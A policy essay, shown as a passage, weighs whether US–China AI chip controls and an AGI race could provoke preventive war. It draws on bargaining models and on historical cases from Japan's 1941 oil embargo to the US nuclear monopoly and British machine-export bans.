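AI is only partly visible, since satellites can photograph a data centre but not what its chips are computing. Much of the investment is also commercial, and a threat that would stop a government from building a missile may not stop thousands of companies from buying better software. The conditions for peace in Debs and Monteiro's model are therefore harder to meet with AI than with, say, a large fleet.

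Uncertainty could lead to mistaken wars. Take the case in which domination is a loss of 10, but the follower is unsure whether the leader will gain the power to dominate it. If the leader does not, the follower keeps half the prize from next year. When the loss from fighting is 6, the follower prefers to attack only if it thinks domination is more than 85 per cent likely. When the loss is 2, it attacks at anything above 56 per cent. Even if its estimates were accurate, nearly half of the attacks it made at that lower threshold would be against a leader that was never going to dominate it. Ways of attacking that harm the follower less therefore make mistakes more likely.

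### Trade that a state expects to lose

The follower may worry about losing imports as well as about its chances in a war. In the political scientist Dale Copeland's trade-expectations theory, a state that depends on imports wants peace as long as it expects the trade to continue. If it expects its suppliers to cut it off, its dependence gives it a reason to fight before the shortage weakens it. According to Levy's *Preventive War*, Copeland explains Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 this way.

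Suppose the follower receives 0.5 of the prize each year, of which 0.3 depends on imported chips. If the trade continues, peace is worth 5. If the leader ends it next year and offers nothing in return, peace is worth 0.5 + (0.9 × 2) = 2.3, which is less than the 3 the follower could expect from fighting, even though its chance of winning has not changed. The follower attacks if it thinks the cut-off is more than 74 per cent likely.

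However, this calculation assumes that a victorious follower gets the imports back. An army that captures an oilfield can pump the oil, but one that captured a Taiwanese chip factory would still need foreign machines, spare parts and chemicals, as well as engineers willing to work for it. A follower without chips therefore has less to gain from conquest than one without oil. It might still attack to bring the leader down to its own level, which would only require destroying the factory. Instead of paying for a war, it could also build its own factories, as China is doing, and become less vulnerable each year.

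### How denial changes the calculation

Denial can make the shift in power larger and faster. Rhodium Group expects strict enforcement to double the American lead in compute in 2027. If Chinese leaders thought this would give the United States military superiority within a few years, they would have less time to bargain.

Denial can also make the leader safer. A country that fears its rival will overtake it has a reason to attack before that happens, and chip controls may relieve that fear peacefully. Without them, the United States might worry that China would combine equally good AI with its much larger robot industry. Controls shift some of the danger of decline from one country to the other, so they make war less likely overall only if the country now falling behind is less willing or less able to attack than the other would have been.

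The effect on expected trade depends on how predictable the rules are. In the chip example, a dependable supply that leaves the follower with 0.4 a year is worth 4, which is enough to keep the peace. A full supply that leaves it with 0.5 a year, but with an 80 per cent chance of a cut-off next year, is worth 2.84, and the follower fights. The American and Chinese measures look more like the second case. Washington cut off foreign users of Anthropic's best models by letter, and the two governments have extended their trade truce by only two months. Each side depends on the other for something, so both have reason to expect a cut-off.

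Denial also makes the leader's promises less believable. Patell and Guest identify two problems a leader would face in promising restraint. A penalty that seems large today may be trivial to a state that AI has made many times richer, and the leader's intentions may change, because new people take office or power changes those who hold it. If the leader has already used its control of chips to stay ahead, the follower has some evidence of how the leader might use a much larger advantage.

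But a modest increase in trust could be enough to keep the follower from attacking. Patell and Guest point out that the follower will probably be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the leader will gain one, and whether the leader would use it to destroy other states. The follower may also expect to catch up later.

### RAND's study of preventive attack

RAND has also studied how these pressures might apply to AGI. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), set out the variables that make a preventive attack more or less attractive. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, lists the four main ones from the study:

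- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect;
- how well different preventive strategies would work;
- what those strategies would cost;
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

The worked example leaves out the second variable and assumes that a war settles everything. An attack on data centres might only delay the leader's project, and the leader could rebuild in better protected places. A six-month delay is worth much less to the attacker than a permanent victory, and the attacker might still face full retaliation.

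A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies the variables to three scenarios for preventive military action. It concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that states are more likely to attack to preserve their own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. According to the passage that Import AI quotes, the risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last.

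The arithmetic of the commitment problem supports the finding that the stronger state would be more likely to attack, because a state with a monopoly has more to lose. Suppose it has a 0.9 chance of winning a war today, which will fall to 0.5 when its rival also gets AGI. With the original war cost of 2, fighting now is worth 7. Peace is worth at most 3.7 if the rival later drives a hard bargain, and only 7.3 even if the rival is as generous as Powell's condition allows. The monopolist also knows that AGI works, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast, against an opponent that may already be stronger. If the rival has nuclear weapons, however, an attack could still do the monopolist too much harm to be worthwhile.

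A policy of access denial may be most dangerous when it starts to fail. A leading state that has spent years keeping AGI from its rival, and then learns that the rival is about to build it anyway, has to choose between losing its monopoly and defending it by force.

### The Manhattan Trap

Supporters of an American race to superintelligence assume that superintelligence will give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their survival first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues, without defending these assumptions, that anyone who accepts them must also accept that China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack to stop it.

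They describe three cases in which a rival might not attack. The rival may not understand what superintelligence would mean, but this contradicts the case for racing. The project may stay secret, which they consider unlikely because it would be so large. The rival may also believe that it can win the race itself, in which case the United States cannot be confident of victory.

The last exception seems to fit the present best, since Chinese models are only months behind. A state that is behind but still hopes to win has a reason to spend its money on research and avoid a war that might destroy its own laboratories. Denying it access is risky because controls strict enough to end that hope would also remove this reason to avoid war.

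Katzke and Futerman recognise that an attack could bring nuclear retaliation, but reply that a government might expect to keep the war limited, for example by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories. The government would have to strike before the project was complete. Their argument also requires superintelligence to arrive suddenly and to defeat the rival's nuclear forces. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up or intervene early.

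The two authors call the race a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to a race and races only if it expects the other to. Abraham and colleagues instead describe a prisoner's dilemma, and the main difference is how dangerous racing is. A serious risk of war would make speeding up less attractive, which can make mutual restraint stable in Abraham and colleagues' model too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a formal model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

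The Manhattan Trap makes a conditional argument, so RAND's low estimate of the risk does not refute it. Katzke and Futerman assume that leaders hold beliefs close to those RAND associates with the highest risk. In practice, they and RAND disagree about how likely leaders are to hold those beliefs, and whether leaders would think an attack could succeed with consequences they could bear.

### Whether leaders would believe in the shift

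A government will not start a war to stop superintelligence if it thinks the technology is science fiction. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, examines the premise that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. One point against the premise is that many influential people in China are sceptical about superintelligence. Another is that Beijing has limited imports of H200 AI chips.

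In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even AGI would not let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a single strike or build a perfect defence against them. He reasons that nobody could test such a strike realistically, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or find other ways to deliver them. If he is right, a follower with nuclear weapons could still defend itself even if it became poorer, so the argument that it would attack to avoid being dominated does not apply.

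But in the same collection Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not it is true. Prominent Americans are giving foreign governments reasons to believe in the shift. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Katzke and Futerman cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has called for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". A Chinese official could take such remarks as salesmanship or as a description of a real plan.

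A summary of another RAND paper, *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, says that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to act especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while the danger remains unclear. According to Import AI, experts face a dilemma because convincing governments that AI will transform the balance of power may help those governments prepare, but may also give them a reason to attack.

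Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the 2025 collection, thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI. She argues that faster and more open development could be safer. Openness can prevent a war that rests on a false fear, but Powell's reading of the 1930s suggests that it would also confirm a justified fear. British leaders were unsure of Hitler's aims and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. As they learned more, they became readier to fight because they concluded that no acceptable concession would be enough.

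The timing of a change of mind would also matter. In the earlier example, the follower's forces stay stronger for five and a half years. If its government became convinced of its decline in the second year, it could still attack while its forces were stronger. If it became convinced in the eighth year, it would have a better reason to be afraid but a much worse chance of winning.

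## Cases in which fear of decline ended in war or attack

### Japan, 1940–41

Japan had strong forces in 1941, but its prospects were poor. Its navy was more powerful than the American and British fleets in the Pacific combined, according to *Japan's Decision for War*, Morton's essay in a US Army history. But American industry was about ten times the size of Japan's, and the United States had begun to rearm. Japan also imported 90 per cent of its oil, at least three-quarters of it from the United States.

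*Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) describes how Washington used this dependence, withholding one group of goods after another to punish Japan for its war in China and its alliance with Germany.

| Date | American measure |
|---|---|
| January 1940 | Ends its commercial treaty with Japan |
| July 1940 | Bans sales of aviation petrol, some lubricants and certain grades of steel and scrap iron |
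| September 1940 | Bans sales of all scrap iron |
| December 1940 | Adds iron ore and steel |
| January 1941 | Adds copper, brass, bronze, zinc, nickel and potash |
| July 1941 | Freezes Japanese assets in the United States |

Washington justified nearly all the early bans by saying it needed the goods for its own rearmament. The asset freeze went much further, because Japan could no longer use its dollars to buy oil. Britain and the Netherlands froze Japanese assets too, and Japan lost between half and three-quarters of its foreign trade. It had enough oil for 18 to 24 months of normal use, and less if it mounted large new operations.

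On 6 September Japan's leaders met in front of the emperor. The navy's chief of staff, Nagano (1941), in *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*, gave two reasons why waiting was dangerous. Japan's oil was running down "day by day", and by the second half of 1942 American forces would be so strong that Japan would struggle to oppose them. The embargo caused the oil shortage, but American rearmament would have gone on even if the oil had kept flowing.

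Nagano admitted that Japan could neither invade the United States nor break its will to fight. Japan could only quickly seize the oil and other resources of Southeast Asia, fortify its gains and hope to hold them. He also urged the government to avoid war if possible. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned that Japan "must not start a war with so little chance of success".

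In the *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941 (Tentative Translation)*, Japan's leaders agreed to decide on war if diplomacy offered no prospect of success by early October. That deadline passed, the prime minister resigned, and General Tojo replaced him. In November Tojo told his colleagues, "Two years from now we will have no petroleum for military use." He feared that Japan would become a third-class nation if it "just sat tight". The government made its final decision to go to war on 1 December and attacked within a week.

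In November Japan proposed to leave southern Indochina at once if the United States resumed trade, supplied oil and stayed out of Japan's dealings with China. The US secretary of state, Cordell Hull, thought that accepting would be "virtually a surrender". Washington wanted Japan to leave China as well. Record points out that even a deal on oil would have left Japan dependent on later American decisions. Washington could have supplied just enough oil to keep the country going, or later made demands about Manchuria and Korea. This is another example of the commitment problem, and it also fits Copeland's trade-expectations theory.

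But Japan's expansion began long before the embargo. In ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, the historian Michael Barnhart traces it to the army's study of the First World War. Japanese officers concluded that Germany had lost because it could not import enough materials, and that Japan was even more vulnerable, so they decided to conquer territory that had the materials. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937, which used up the stocks it was trying to secure and antagonised its main supplier.

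Japan's army was training three divisions for the tropics by the end of 1940, and on 2 July 1941 the government approved an advance into Indochina and Thailand even at the risk of war with Britain and America. The United States froze Japanese assets more than three weeks later, in response to the advance. Record calls Japanese aggression the root cause of the war, and the order of events supports him, since Japan already intended to expand before the embargo limited the time it had to do so.

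### Whether Washington intended a total cut-off

President Roosevelt had long resisted cutting off Japan's oil. According to Prologue Magazine, when a cabinet member urged him to do it in June 1941, he asked whether the advice would stand if an embargo were to "tip the delicate scales" and make Japan attack Russia or the Dutch East Indies. The *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Welles)* (1941) records that on 24 July he told the Japanese ambassador that he had let the oil flow for two years for the same reason. Two days later he froze Japan's assets. He told a colleague that he meant to put a noose around Japan's neck and give it "a jerk now and then".

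The official papers describe only a restriction on oil sales. In *The Under Secretary of State (Welles) to President Roosevelt*, Welles proposed on 31 July that Japan should still be able to buy low-grade oil, up to the amounts it had bought in 1935–36. Roosevelt approved. The next day Welles (1941) cancelled the old export licences in *The Acting Secretary of State to Collectors of Customs*, and by 11 August the State Department had issued some new ones for Japan. But a Japanese buyer needed a second licence to release the frozen dollars. Under the procedure the Treasury Department (1941) set out on 7 August, officials would refuse it unless the buyer had an export licence. Record says that in practice they refused every request.

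In the older account, a few officials led by Dean Acheson at the State Department turned Roosevelt's limited measure into a total embargo without his knowledge. He found out after returning from a meeting with Winston Churchill in August, and by then reversing it would have looked weak. The U.S. Naval Institute's summary of *Bankrupting the Enemy*, a book it published on the freeze, still gives this account.

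*Democracy, Deception, and Entry into War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2013), an exchange among political scientists and historians, mostly treats Roosevelt as the one in charge. Marc Trachtenberg cites evidence published by the historian Waldo Heinrichs in 1988 that Roosevelt authorised the embargo through Welles. Dan Reiter found that American newspapers were calling the freeze a full embargo from the start, so Roosevelt could hardly have missed it. Reiter thinks Roosevelt wanted to deter Japan, but Trachtenberg thinks he knowingly set a course for war, probably as a way into the war against Germany.

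Roosevelt most likely approved a limited trade on paper, left himself room to tighten it, and let the stoppage stand once it had happened. If he had ordered a total ban in July, the licences of 11 August would be hard to explain. It is also hard to believe, given the newspaper coverage, that he went weeks without knowing about the stoppage. His motive is harder to establish because he rarely told anyone his full reasoning.

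None of this mattered much in Tokyo, because the oil had stopped arriving. Today, too, a government may be unable to tell whether a licence is delayed by policy or by an obstructive official. In the South China Morning Post article *Beware a new generation of 'Washington Warriors' bent on deterring China*, Gal Luft uses 1941 to warn that mid-level officials can push a president into a position he cannot back out of. If Heinrichs is right, 1941 is the wrong example, but officials could still put a president in that position.

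American officials also misjudged how Japan would respond. Barnhart says that the State Department consistently thought Japan's economy was too weak for it to risk a war. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, State Department officials thought Japan had become less likely, for the time being, to answer an oil embargo by seizing the Dutch East Indies. Acheson argued that no rational Japanese could expect anything but disaster from attacking the United States. Many Japanese leaders agreed that the odds were poor but attacked because they thought the alternative was worse.

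### Whether chips are like oil

The investor Ray Dalio compared the American controls on China to oil restrictions before the Second World War, saying "Chips is like oil back then" (Pringle, 2023, *Ray Dalio warns Biden's chip ban is similar to the pre-WW2 oil*). A year earlier, James Rogan, a former US diplomat, drew the same parallel in Washington Examiner's *Biden's justified semiconductor restrictions bring a war with China closer*, though he supported the controls. BloombergQuint's *Japan's Path to World War II Shows Risks of Trump's Huawei Ban* applied the comparison to the earlier American ban on Huawei.

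Warships burn oil every day they are at sea, so a navy that loses its supply will eventually stop, but a chip keeps working after the seller has cut off the buyer. If China never imported another AI chip, it would lose growth, but its missiles, ships and data centres would run tomorrow as they do today.

If China's computing power doubled every year with imported chips but only every two years without them, then after 18 months of denial it would have about 1.7 times its present computing power instead of 2.8 times. That loss is serious and grows over time, but Japan would have had almost no oil left after 18 months of war. Tojo could also predict the year in which his ships would run out of fuel, while a Chinese leader can only estimate how far behind the country will be.

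Japan could also hope to capture the oil it lacked, because the wells of the Dutch East Indies would be far more useful to a conqueror than Taiwan's chip factories would be. Japan could not produce much oil at home, while China already makes AI chips. Japan's oil stockpile shrank as it waited, but China's chip industry may grow stronger with time, which gives Beijing a reason to wait.

The asset freeze of 1941 also ended most of Japan's trade, and the United States would lift it only if Japan gave up much of its empire. The chip controls cover a small part of China's trade with the United States, and Washington does not require China to give up territory to have them lifted. China also has nuclear weapons, so its leaders could not expect, as Japan's did, that a limited war would stay limited.

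Dalio is more convincing about how leaders might think. In both cases, a government that had made self-reliance a goal saw a rival exploit its dependence and concluded that it needed to be more self-reliant. The comparison would also become closer if armed forces came to depend on AI that a foreign supplier could switch off. A drone fleet that ran on rented computing power would then stop like a ship without fuel. Because of that risk, few generals would rent computing power from a rival.

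Some American strategists would like to keep China dependent on imported chips. Pottinger (2023), in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, asks whether the United States and its allies should further restrict chipmaking tools and designs, so that China has to keep importing chips and has more to lose from a conflict. But dependence deters a customer only while the supplier keeps selling. Japan had American oil to lose until the United States cut it off, after which the threat of losing it could no longer restrain Japan.

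### Germany, 1914

Germany feared decline before the First World War even though no rival was withholding technology from it. It had the strongest industry on the European continent and traded worldwide. The case is therefore useful for judging how much fear of decline can contribute to war without such denial.

German leaders feared Russia's growing military strength. After its defeat by Japan in 1905, Russia rebuilt its army, and in 1914 it adopted a programme to enlarge its peacetime forces by roughly 40 per cent by 1917. French loans were paying for railways that would carry those troops to the German frontier faster. Germany planned to use most of its army to defeat France in about six weeks, then turn east before Russia was ready. The plan depended on Russia being slow, and better Russian railways threatened to make it unworkable within about three years.

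Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was inevitable, "the sooner the better". According to Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign minister, Moltke said in the spring of 1914 that Russia would finish arming in two or three years, and urged a preventive war while Germany could still win. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor in 1914, later conceded that the First World War had in a sense been a preventive war. But Jagow wrote his account from memory after the war, and both he and Bethmann Hollweg had reason to shift the blame to the generals.

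Historians disagree about how much this fear drove the decision. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders wanted to expand and were willing to start a great war to do it. Copeland argues that fear of Russia was the main cause. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers*, divides the responsibility among several governments. Other historians think Bethmann Hollweg was gambling that Austria-Hungary could crush Serbia without a wider war.

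The timing suggests that fear of decline was not the only cause. Moltke had wanted war in 1912 and had not got it. Germany declared war only after the Austrian heir had been murdered in June 1914, Austria had acted on its own fear of Serbian nationalism and Russia had decided to mobilise. Fear about 1917 probably made German leaders more willing to risk a general war in that crisis.

Before 1914, Germany's generals could judge Russia's growing strength by counting its divisions and reading railway maps, but a government worried about a rival's AI cannot predict when the software will gain particular abilities. That may make leaders less certain that they must act by a particular year. It could also let an alarmed general choose whichever year best supports the case for acting. The situation in 1914 also differed because a few days' head start in mobilising seemed decisive and nobody had nuclear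 weapons.

### Attacks on Iraq's and Iran's nuclear sites

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Iraq meant to use it to make atomic bombs, and that an attack after the reactor had started up would spread radioactive material over the city. An Israeli election was three weeks away, and Begin feared that if he lost, his opponent would not order the attack.

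Israel attacked to keep a rival from getting nuclear weapons. It was not a weaker state falling behind, since it is widely believed to have had the only nuclear weapons in the Middle East. The attack fits RAND's conclusion that states are more likely to strike to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one.

The raid ended Iraq's hope of making plutonium in that reactor, which France never rebuilt. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied Iraqi sources, argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had been drifting towards a bomb and that the attack led it to make a firm decision to build one. Saddam Hussein started a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium, which was well advanced when the 1991 Gulf War and later inspections ended it. Defenders of the raid can reply that Iraq might have had a bomb by 1991 if the reactor had survived. International inspectors and French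 technicians were watching Osirak, though, and would have had a fair chance of noticing if Iraq had diverted its fuel.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and armed forces on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later with bombs built to reach deeply buried targets. A leaked early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later put it at one to two years. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and some at an American base in Qatar, then suspended its cooperation with international inspectors. The inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade.

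The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a much wider war. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran struck back at Israel and the Gulf states and disrupted oil shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Because the attackers also targeted Iran's missiles and leadership, the interval between the two wars is an imprecise measure of how long the first one delayed Iran's nuclear program. Still, the interval was only eight months, shorter than the Pentagon's lower estimate of the delay.

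Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the attackers could expect missiles, terrorism or a rise in the oil price, but not the loss of their own cities. An American attack on Chinese data centres, or a Chinese attack on American ones, would put the attacker's cities at risk from the first hour. Nuclear programmes also depend on a few special plants, whereas developers can copy an AI model's weights to another building in hours, so bombing a data centre would destroy chips but not necessarily the model.

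### Power shifts that nobody remembers

Historians write about these cases because they ended in war or attack. When leaders accept their state's decline, there is no battle to commemorate and often no record of why they did not attack. A reader who learns about decline from famous wars will therefore overestimate how likely it is to lead to war.

Taylor judged that Europe's great-power wars began as preventive wars. Even if he was right, this doesn't show how often declining powers go to war, because it leaves out the shifts in power that ended peacefully. If ten of 200 sharp shifts in power led to war, and there were no other wars, someone who studied only the wars would find fear of decline behind all of them, even though only one shift in twenty led to war.

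Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017), the best-known attempt at a count, lists 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power challenged a ruling one. Twelve ended in war, and the four peaceful ones include the United States overtaking Britain around 1900. Three-quarters is not a sound base rate, because Allison looked for major rivalries, and a rivalry is more likely to look major if it ended in a major war. Historians also dispute which power was rising in some of his cases, or whether its rise caused the fighting.

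A better count would include every large shift in relative power, whether or not war followed. The result would depend heavily on the minimum size chosen, since small shifts are common and nearly always peaceful. Such a count might also understate the risk of war. If AI doubled one state's output every year while its rival's stayed flat, the shift would be faster than almost any on record, and the many slow declines that ended peacefully would be a poor guide to it.

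## Cases in which denial ended in catch-up or standoff

States have also withheld technology from rivals for years without going to war with them. Britain withheld machinery, the United States withheld the atomic bomb and later encryption, and the Western allies refused to sell certain goods to the Soviet bloc. None of them kept the technology to themselves permanently, but some gained far more time than others.

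### Britain's bans on exporting machines and workers, 1696–1843

In 1696 Parliament banned the export of frames for knitting silk stockings. A 1718 law punished anyone who enticed skilled workers abroad, and a worker who ignored an official warning to come home could lose his property and his rights as a British subject. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists later acts that extended the bans to equipment for making textiles, metal goods, paper, glass, pottery and leather. These bans are the closest historical precedent for withholding robots, because Britain sold goods abroad but refused to sell the machines that made them.

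Workers carried much of the technology in their heads and could take it abroad. John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who supported the exiled Stuart kings, spent decades recruiting English workmen for the French government, according to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*. Engelsberg Ideas' *ASML and the West's technology dilemma* reports that at least 1,000 British artisans went to France between 1710 and 1800. Samuel Slater, who had learned his trade in a Derbyshire cotton mill, told officials he was a farmer, sailed to New York at 21 and by 1793 was running a mill in New England. Foreign spies also came to Britain, some posing as scholarly tourists and others as workmen, according to Weightman's *The Industrial Revolutionaries*.

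Smugglers took machines apart and shipped the pieces separately. They loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could insure it against discovery, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post based on Jeremy's research. William Gladstone, the minister in charge of trade, told Parliament that seizures did little good because an officer who found part of a machine could seize only that part (Hansard, *HC Deb 10 August 1843 vol 71 cc493-516*). Nobody else wanted the part, so the owner could buy it back for almost nothing and export it.

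The water frame, a spinning machine first used in England in 1769, was in France by 1779 and the Netherlands by 1785. Gladstone's cost figures are a better measure of the bans' effect than these dates, because a country needed more than a few machines to build an industry. Foreign manufacturers who depended on smuggled machines paid 50 per cent more than British manufacturers did. Once Belgium and other countries had their own machine makers, the difference was 20 to 30 per cent.

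Gladstone then estimated how much foreigners would gain from repeal. Transport and import duty would cancel out most of the price difference, leaving them a saving of 5 to 10 per cent on each machine. Machinery made up about a twentieth of the value of the finished goods, so their goods would become at most half a per cent cheaper. Gladstone had reason to choose low figures because he was arguing for repeal, and he was describing 1843, when foreigners could already make most of the machines. According to Engelsberg Ideas, economic historians generally think the bans did delay Britain's rivals.

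Britain ended the ban on emigration in 1824, and over the next two decades it licensed more and more exports of machinery. By 1843 it already allowed the export of most machines on the prohibited list, as Hansard's *HL Deb 21 August 1843 vol 71 cc974-82* records. One member of Parliament guessed that smugglers had taken out twice as much machinery in the past year as the £500,000 worth that went through customs. Charles Hindley, who opposed repeal, argued that the government could stop the smuggling by making manufacturers register every machine they built. The Commons backed repeal by 96 votes to 18.

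As with chips today, the people who sold the technology opposed the export bans. Many industrialists complained that the bans shrank their market and encouraged foreigners to develop their own machines, according to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*. Belgium's machine exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, although Gladstone admitted that 1838 was a year of unusual speculation.

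Gladstone also had evidence that Britain could win customers back. Machine makers told him that manufacturers in Zurich had stopped making cotton machinery after Britain relaxed its ban, because they could not compete with Lancashire. The machine makers were not neutral, since they wanted to sell more machines. Their Swiss competitors, unlike China's chipmakers, had no government determined to keep them in business.

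Britain fought France several times while the bans were in force and went to war with the United States in 1812, but those wars were about colonies, revolution, the balance of power in Europe and the treatment of ships and sailors. Countries had little reason to fight over the machines, because a French manufacturer could still buy British yarn, hire a British spinner or order a machine from Belgium, all for far less than the cost of a war. The bans also had a commercial purpose, and Econlib's *Export protectionism back to the future* finds no apparent national security motive. Foreign governments could therefore treat them as unfair competition and had no reason to see them as preparation for an attack.

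### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

The McMahon Act of August 1946 made it a crime to give secret atomic information to any foreign country. It applied even to Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb and whose government had a wartime promise of continued cooperation. This led Britain to decide in January 1947 to start its own expensive bomb programme, and it tested a bomb in October 1952. Congress allowed full cooperation again only in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb.

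The Soviet Union already had much of the information. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, and other spies had passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Soviet scientists had begun work during the war, but *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) finds that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki accelerated the Soviet project and restarted Britain's. In August 1945 Stalin put his police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge. The project had priority for money and materials even though the war had ruined the country, and it used prisoners to build its plants.

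The Soviet Union took longer to get uranium and build factories than to get the design for an atomic bomb. It first tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. That July, the CIA had given mid-1953 as the most likely date. American leaders who relied on that estimate would have expected their monopoly to last four more years, but it ended in less than two months.

Hatz reports that Toby Ord takes this episode as a warning that key ideas would leak, and rival teams would stay close behind, even if AI laboratories were as secretive as Los Alamos. It is plausible that ideas would leak, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to turn a stolen design into a bomb. A leader can therefore keep an advantage for some time after losing its secrets if the rival lacks the equipment to use them.

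### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international atomic energy authority that would own all uranium and thorium mines, run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry and inspect the rest. Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. Under his plan, no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules, and the United States would begin destroying its bombs only after the system was in place.

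Soviet leaders disliked Western inspections, and the veto mattered to them because they thought the United States already had an unfair advantage in the Security Council (Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*). They also saw the US plan as an attempt to keep America dominant. The Soviet counterproposal, the Gromyko Plan, reversed the order by requiring all bombs to be destroyed before controls began. The Americans feared that the Soviet Union would then build bombs in secret.

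The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to take the first risk, which is a commitment problem. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own project while the United States still had bombs. Even after giving up those bombs, the Americans would have known how to make more. A leader in AI that promised to share its technology once its rival had stopped competing would be making a similar offer.

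Stalin might have refused any plan. Carnegie Endowment (2005) says he was close to having a bomb and would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty, though in 1946 the first Soviet test was still three years away. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks had more than enough reasons to fail, including mutual distrust and conflicts elsewhere. By the middle of 1946, the American government had largely given up hope of agreement. Robert Oppenheimer, the main author of the March proposal, later called Baruch's version "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

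Hatz cites a study that contrasts the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limited the spread of nuclear weapons. According to the study, the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

### American talk of preventive war

The United States had a strong motive to attack while only it had the bomb. Preventive war became a widespread idea among American planners, but they often spoke of it cryptically because striking first went against a national ideal, as the military historian Gentile explains. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) set out the case after the Soviet test: the United States would probably keep making more bombs than the Soviet Union, but its advantage would still shrink, because 500 bombs would be as decisive as 50,000. Once the Russians had a couple of hundred,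 they could destroy America's industrial centres.

In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, set off a public debate by saying in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The government disowned the remark. An air force general lost his command after telling a newspaper that he could destroy Russia's atomic bomb plants.

The United States had practical as well as moral reasons for restraint. It had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. In April 1950, when the arsenal had grown to hundreds, the National Security Council's secret policy paper *NSC 68* still judged that an atomic attack would be a powerful blow but would probably not make Moscow surrender. It said that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. The Eisenhower administration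 reconsidered preventive war and formally rejected it in January 1955.

In RAND's analysis, a state is most likely to attack when trying to preserve a monopoly. The United States was in that position with nuclear weapons for four years and did not attack, partly because its monopoly was less useful than it seemed.

The Soviet Union was weaker than the United States and faced a hostile rival with a new weapon, but it built its own bomb rather than attack. The American nuclear monopoly still didn't prevent dangerous crises, such as the Soviet blockade of West Berlin in 1948 and 1949.

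Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares those years with the present. He argues that China, fearing an American lead in AI, may consider acting first, most plausibly by taking control of trade with Taiwan and its chip factories. He calls the comparison imperfect and notes how restrained the United States was in the late 1940s. China is in some ways less exposed than the Soviet Union was then. Its best public AI models are a few months behind, whereas the Soviet Union was four years behind in building the bomb, and China already has nuclear weapons. But Taiwan's factories make chips that China cannot yet match, while the Soviet Union had nothing comparable within reach that would have given it the bomb.

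### Plans to attack China's nuclear programme

The United States considered preventive action again when China was about to get the bomb. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help stop China or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. American officials studied air strikes, sabotage and a raid by Nationalist Chinese troops from Taiwan.

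A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the military balance enough to justify the risks of attacking China's nuclear sites. The United States did not know where all the important sites were, and China could rebuild any it lost. An unprovoked attack could also start a war and would alarm America's allies. On 15 September, President Johnson and his senior advisers decided to let China test a bomb rather than attack alone, but left open the possibility of joint action with Moscow. China tested its first bomb a month later.

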